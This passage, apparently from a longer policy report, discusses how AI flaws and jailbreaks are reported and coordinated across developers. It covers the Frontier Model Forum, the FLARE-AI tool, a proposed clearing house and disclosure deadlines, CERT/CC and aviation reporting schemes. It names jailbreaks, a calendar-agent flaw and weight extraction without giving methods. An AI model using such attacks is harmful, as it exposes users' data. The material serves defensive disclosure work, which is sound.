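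In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Three months later, the Forum wrote that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gave figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share flaws or whether any of the flaws came from outside reporters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

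One reported use of the Forum mainly protects the companies. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods in April 2026 for detecting distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They were trying to stop Chinese developers from copying their models this way. This at least suggests that fierce competitors can share sensitive information when they all benefit.

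The Forum's channel would suit the calendar flaw well, because all four affected companies are members. OpenAI could pass the report to the other three on the day it arrived. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes no rule for sharing outsiders' reports or for telling outsiders when their reports are shared. The researcher wouldn't know whether OpenAI had passed the report on, so it would be sensible to report the flaw to all four companies anyway.

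The Forum deliberately limits sharing to the most serious and distinctive risks of advanced AI, so a report about a chatbot giving the wrong dose for a child, or about one person's delusion, would probably not qualify. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

Developers could make this channel more useful to outsiders by adding a tick box to their own forms that lets reporters give the company permission to pass the report to other affected developers. The company could then tell the reporter who had received it. Most of the legal work for this is already done among the Forum's members.

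### How FLARE-AI prepares and sends a report

The open-source system FLARE-AI, which Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues released on 1 July 2026, is meant to let people write a report once and send it to everyone it concerns.

The form has eight steps, starting with the three yes-or-no questions about existing harm, malicious use and child sexual abuse material. For the calendar flaw, the answers are no, yes and no, so it counts as a vulnerability. If an attacker had already stolen someone's messages, it would count as a security incident. A flaw that no attacker could exploit counts as a hazard if it has caused no harm yet, and as a real-world incident if it has.

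Because an attacker could use the calendar flaw, the form includes questions about the access an attacker would need and their possible goals. Someone reporting the pharmacy chatbot's dose would not see these questions. The researcher then selects the affected products, and the form displays links to the policies that the flaw may violate. The product selection could be clearer, as academics who commented on an early version were unsure whether to select every affected model separately or indicate in another way that a flaw affected several companies.

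The 6 required fields are far fewer than the 17 or 18 on the three company forms. A researcher with good evidence can use the optional fields to add steps to reproduce the attack, files with a description of each, and any plans to publish.

FLARE-AI produces the finished report as a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can interpret it. Longpre and colleagues give an example report about an attack that extracted part of the weights of OpenAI models. Its labels give the attack's severity as "high", its prevalence as "uncommon" and the planned time to publication as 1 to 30 days. A recipient's software could use these labels to put the report in the right queue without interpreting the written description. FLARE-AI can also convert reports to other formats, such as the one CERT/CC uses, and leave out fields that a recipient doesn't need.

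Finally, the researcher chooses who receives the report. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on the researcher's answers. For the calendar report, it would select all four developers, and CERT/CC because the flaw is a security vulnerability. It would also select incident databases if the flaw had already harmed someone. The researcher can change the selection, or download the file and send it themselves, which matters if a secrecy agreement with one developer might forbid telling the others.

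A report sent this way reaches recipients through a direct connection between computer systems or at an official email address. The design also lets recipients send status updates to the researcher and to coordinators such as CERT/CC. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its own servers.

### What FLARE-AI cannot do yet

Most of this delivery system was not working at launch. Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For other recipients, the researcher would get a well-organised file and a list of places to send it. Copying answers from a finished report is still quicker than starting again, but the researcher would have to submit much of the calendar report by hand.

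A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage with it. Its connection to CERT/CC seems to be one of the more advanced ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a CMU engineer worked on linking FLARE-AI to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate with software companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on FLARE-AI during its development, but this does not commit them to act on reports they receive through it.

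Getting a report to every company would not change what each one accepts either. Google could still close a correctly formatted jailbreak report as out of scope, and a delivered report may get no reply, as happened when Barton-Cooper emailed xAI. FLARE-AI mainly saves reporters from having to find each company's address and answer the same questions repeatedly.

Longpre and colleagues list FLARE-AI's effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination as questions for future research. A rise in the number of reports would be hard to interpret because many might be trivial. A better test would measure how many of the developers affected by a shared flaw receive a report, and how long each takes to fix the problem. The group could then compare these results for flaws reported through FLARE-AI and similar flaws reported without it.

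Easy delivery also lets bad reports waste more time. If triagers at 12 organisations each spend ten minutes on a trivial report, it takes up two hours in total. Security researchers who tried the form warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise reports with similar meanings. FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports to compare, which makes this harder.

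Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, raised the same concern in an article reposted by traeai. Chowdhury thinks FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers, but warned that a reporting scheme needs the backing of credible, authoritative organisations. A bill in the US House of Representatives might provide some of that backing. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

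### The case for an independent clearing house

A clearing house would go further than FLARE-AI by having its own staff read each report before passing it on. One specialist could reject a mistaken report on behalf of all 12 organisations, cutting the wasted work from two hours to ten minutes.

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a version of this called an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would route each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including companies that supply data, host models or build apps on them. After a delay, it would also inform the public. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out a more detailed plan for reporting jailbreaks, with four functions.

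**Intake.** The clearing house would accept reports from users and researchers all year round. It would check their identities and ask them to keep harmful details secret, but let them describe their work in general terms later. Identity checks make sense when someone submits a recipe for a weapon, but would be an unnecessary obstacle for the parent reporting a wrong dose. A clearing house that accepted every kind of flaw would therefore need a lighter process for such reports.

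**Grading.** Staff would score each jailbreak on one scale for all developers, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. Anthropic has already drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed a more general one in November 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The Forum's scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. The Forum is funded and run by the companies whose models would be graded, so an independent body should apply the scale and be free to change it.

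The clearing house would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline after which the researcher could publish. It would also help developers share fixes, for example by storing examples of a jailbreak that they could all use to train their filters.

Researchers would receive public credit and a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearing house would publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long they took to fix. These figures would be fairer than a developer's own totals, because a company couldn't look safer by having a worse reporting page. Popular models would still attract more testers, so readers would need to know roughly how much testing each model had received.

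The deadline would be the hardest part to get right for the calendar flaw. Suppose the clearing house allows 45 days, and the four companies need 5, 20, 40 and 70 days to fix it. The first company has to keep its fix quiet for 40 days to avoid exposing the others, though it may want to warn its customers sooner. The fourth company's users are exposed to a publicly known flaw for 25 days. A longer deadline would help the fourth company, but it would make the others wait longer and reduce the pressure on everyone. Publishing only a general description on day 45 and the working attack after the last fix seems a reasonable compromise, provided there is a final date that a slow company cannot postpone.

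### The main objections to a clearing house

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids much of this risk by not keeping reports, but a clearing house would have to keep some information to grade a jailbreak or track a fix. The companies already hold similar material in their own inboxes and bounty programmes, but a single break-in at a central store could expose flaws in all of their models.

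Telling more people also increases the chance of a leak, even if nobody breaks in. If each organisation that receives a report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four organisations and about 22% with 12. A clearing house should therefore notify only organisations that can fix the flaw or protect people from it. It could also keep the working attack separate from the general record, restrict who can open it, and delete it once developers no longer need it for testing.

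These precautions matter most for flaws that few people could find on their own. Once a jailbreak is circulating on social media, keeping it secret protects nobody, so it is better to notify every developer quickly.

The other serious objection is that companies have to choose to take part. If they don't, there may be no money for bounties and no way to share fixes. But a clearing house could still do a lot if only some refused. It could send reports to a company's public address, record when it sent them, and publish a general description after the deadline whether or not the company had answered. A company that ignored these reports would appear in the statistics with no fixes, and its customers could ask why.

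A law could also require companies to take part. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to create channels for users' reports, according to Wei and Heim. Requiring companies to cooperate with a body that also serves their rivals would be a bigger step. In the United States, the NIST bill would create a database, but a database alone would not notify anyone or set a deadline for a fix.

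The US government has already started a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to repair first. A clearing house for AI flaws should probably start with a similarly modest aim, such as handling only jailbreaks that affect at least two developers and concern weapons or cyberattacks. This would limit the number of reports and give the staff time to show companies that they can keep information confidential.

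### Routes that bypass the developer

Reporters who can't get a developer's attention can already send their reports to other places. These places differ in what they accept and how much pressure they can put on a company.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. A reporter has to explain why the event meets the legal definition, which would be hard for most users. The calendar flaw would not meet it, because nobody has been hurt.

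The act doesn't let the office order a fix, but the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to report a critical safety incident. A credible public report could reveal that a developer knew about such an incident and didn't report it. The route is therefore most useful for the rare cases serious enough to qualify, especially if the reporter can show that the developer knew.

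CERT/CC suits the calendar flaw much better. Its staff and a team at Carnegie Mellon that specialises in AI security review a report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told the university that someone who reports a problem in one system is "not looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. CERT/CC can look for it across vendors, and can include companies that have built products on the affected models.

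CERT/CC can also publish a vulnerability note and assign the flaw a CVE ID, a number in a public catalogue that security teams check. It can't force a company to fix anything, but knowing that customers may read the note puts pressure on the company. That pressure is weaker when customers can't protect themselves. A business that reads a note can turn off an agent's access to calendars, but it can't repair the model. CERT/CC also deals mainly with security, so its process would be a poor fit for problems that involve no attacker, such as a model gradually reinforcing a user's delusion or giving the wrong dose of a drug.

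The AI Incident Database accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any company's system. Its editors collect incidents that have appeared in the news, so an incident without coverage may be hard to get listed. The database has no process for coordinating fixes with developers, and because it is public, it is the wrong place to report an attack that still works.

The database is good at showing patterns across companies. If ten news reports describe delusions involving four chatbots, someone searching the database can see that the problem isn't limited to one developer. But Wei and Heim note that databases like this often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the main contributors to this one come from civil society rather than industry or government.

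The table compares the three routes for the calendar flaw and for a delusion like Allan Brooks's.

| Route | Calendar flaw | Delusion without physical injury | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's public reporting mechanism | Does not qualify until it causes a listed harm | Does not qualify | Nothing directly; a report may lead to penalties if the developer broke the law |
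| CERT/CC | Good fit; can notify all four companies | Poor fit | Nothing by law; can publish a note that customers will see |
| AI Incident Database | Poor fit until someone suffers harm and the flaw is fixed | Good fit if the news has covered it | Nothing; can add to a public record |

None of these routes can oblige a developer to fix a model, so a reporter should normally write to the developer too. It helps to tell each recipient who else has the report. The coordination organisations that advised on FLARE-AI asked for a field for this information, so that two of them would not contact the same company separately.

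### What aviation and other industries teach

Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives people one place to report incidents such as oil spills and railway accidents. Staff forward each report to the agency responsible, so the caller doesn't need to know which one that is. FLARE-AI is meant to do something similar, but government agencies have a duty to deal with the reports they receive, and AI developers mostly don't.

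The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) solved a different problem, which was that people were afraid to admit their mistakes. A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong height may know exactly why it happened, but has a reason not to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA therefore had NASA run the system. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no power to punish the people who write to it.

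The pilot has little to lose by reporting, because the system offers confidentiality and limited immunity from FAA penalties. Other pilots learn about a confusing instruction before it causes a crash. The FAA also involved pilots, airlines and others in the industry early in the design, and the system regularly sends out information about the hazards it finds. Wei and Heim credit all of this for the system's success.

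ASRS has received 2 million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year, and some contained information that was not available anywhere else. ChatGPT's users might send 80,000 reports a week, which is about two years' worth of ASRS reports. Reading every report closely would be much harder in a similar system covering all AI products.

People who report AI flaws also differ from pilots. A parent or an outside researcher usually hasn't made the mistake they are reporting, so a promise not to punish mistakes does little for them. They need protection from account bans and lawsuits, and some need anonymity. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of reprisal can persist even when reporting is anonymous, so promises alone may not persuade everyone.

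The aviation model applies more directly to reports that developers make to each other or to a neutral body. A company that finds the calendar flaw in its own agent is in roughly the pilot's position, because admitting the problem could bring lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. Confidentiality and limited immunity might persuade it to warn the other three. The Frontier Model Forum gives a related warning that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

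But immunity is only valuable to someone who would otherwise face punishment. The FAA's offer of immunity gave pilots a reason to report because the agency could take away their licences. An AI developer that keeps a near miss secret today usually faces no penalty, so a regulator has little to waive. A protected channel would probably work better alongside a rule that penalised companies for concealing serious flaws.

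Airlines and AI developers also compete differently. Airlines compete on price and routes, but a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. AI developers compete partly on what their models can do, and explaining a flaw may require revealing how they trained a model. AI also involves many more kinds of organisation, since a single model may be used in a pharmacy, a school and a bank. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

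NASA also ran a version of ASRS for the railways, but few companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies evidently needed to see that their reports led to something useful, as well as having neutral management and confidentiality. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). SAFE will also have to show companies that their reports are useful.

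The way the US investigates transport accidents may suggest a better incentive. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot regulate companies, but it lets outside parties contribute to its investigations, and they cooperate partly to learn what went wrong. A clearing house for AI flaws could similarly share its collections of jailbreaks and tested fixes only with developers that accepted its reports and published their response times. It would still warn other developers about flaws in their own models, which would give their users some protection, but those developers would have to do more of the repair work alone.
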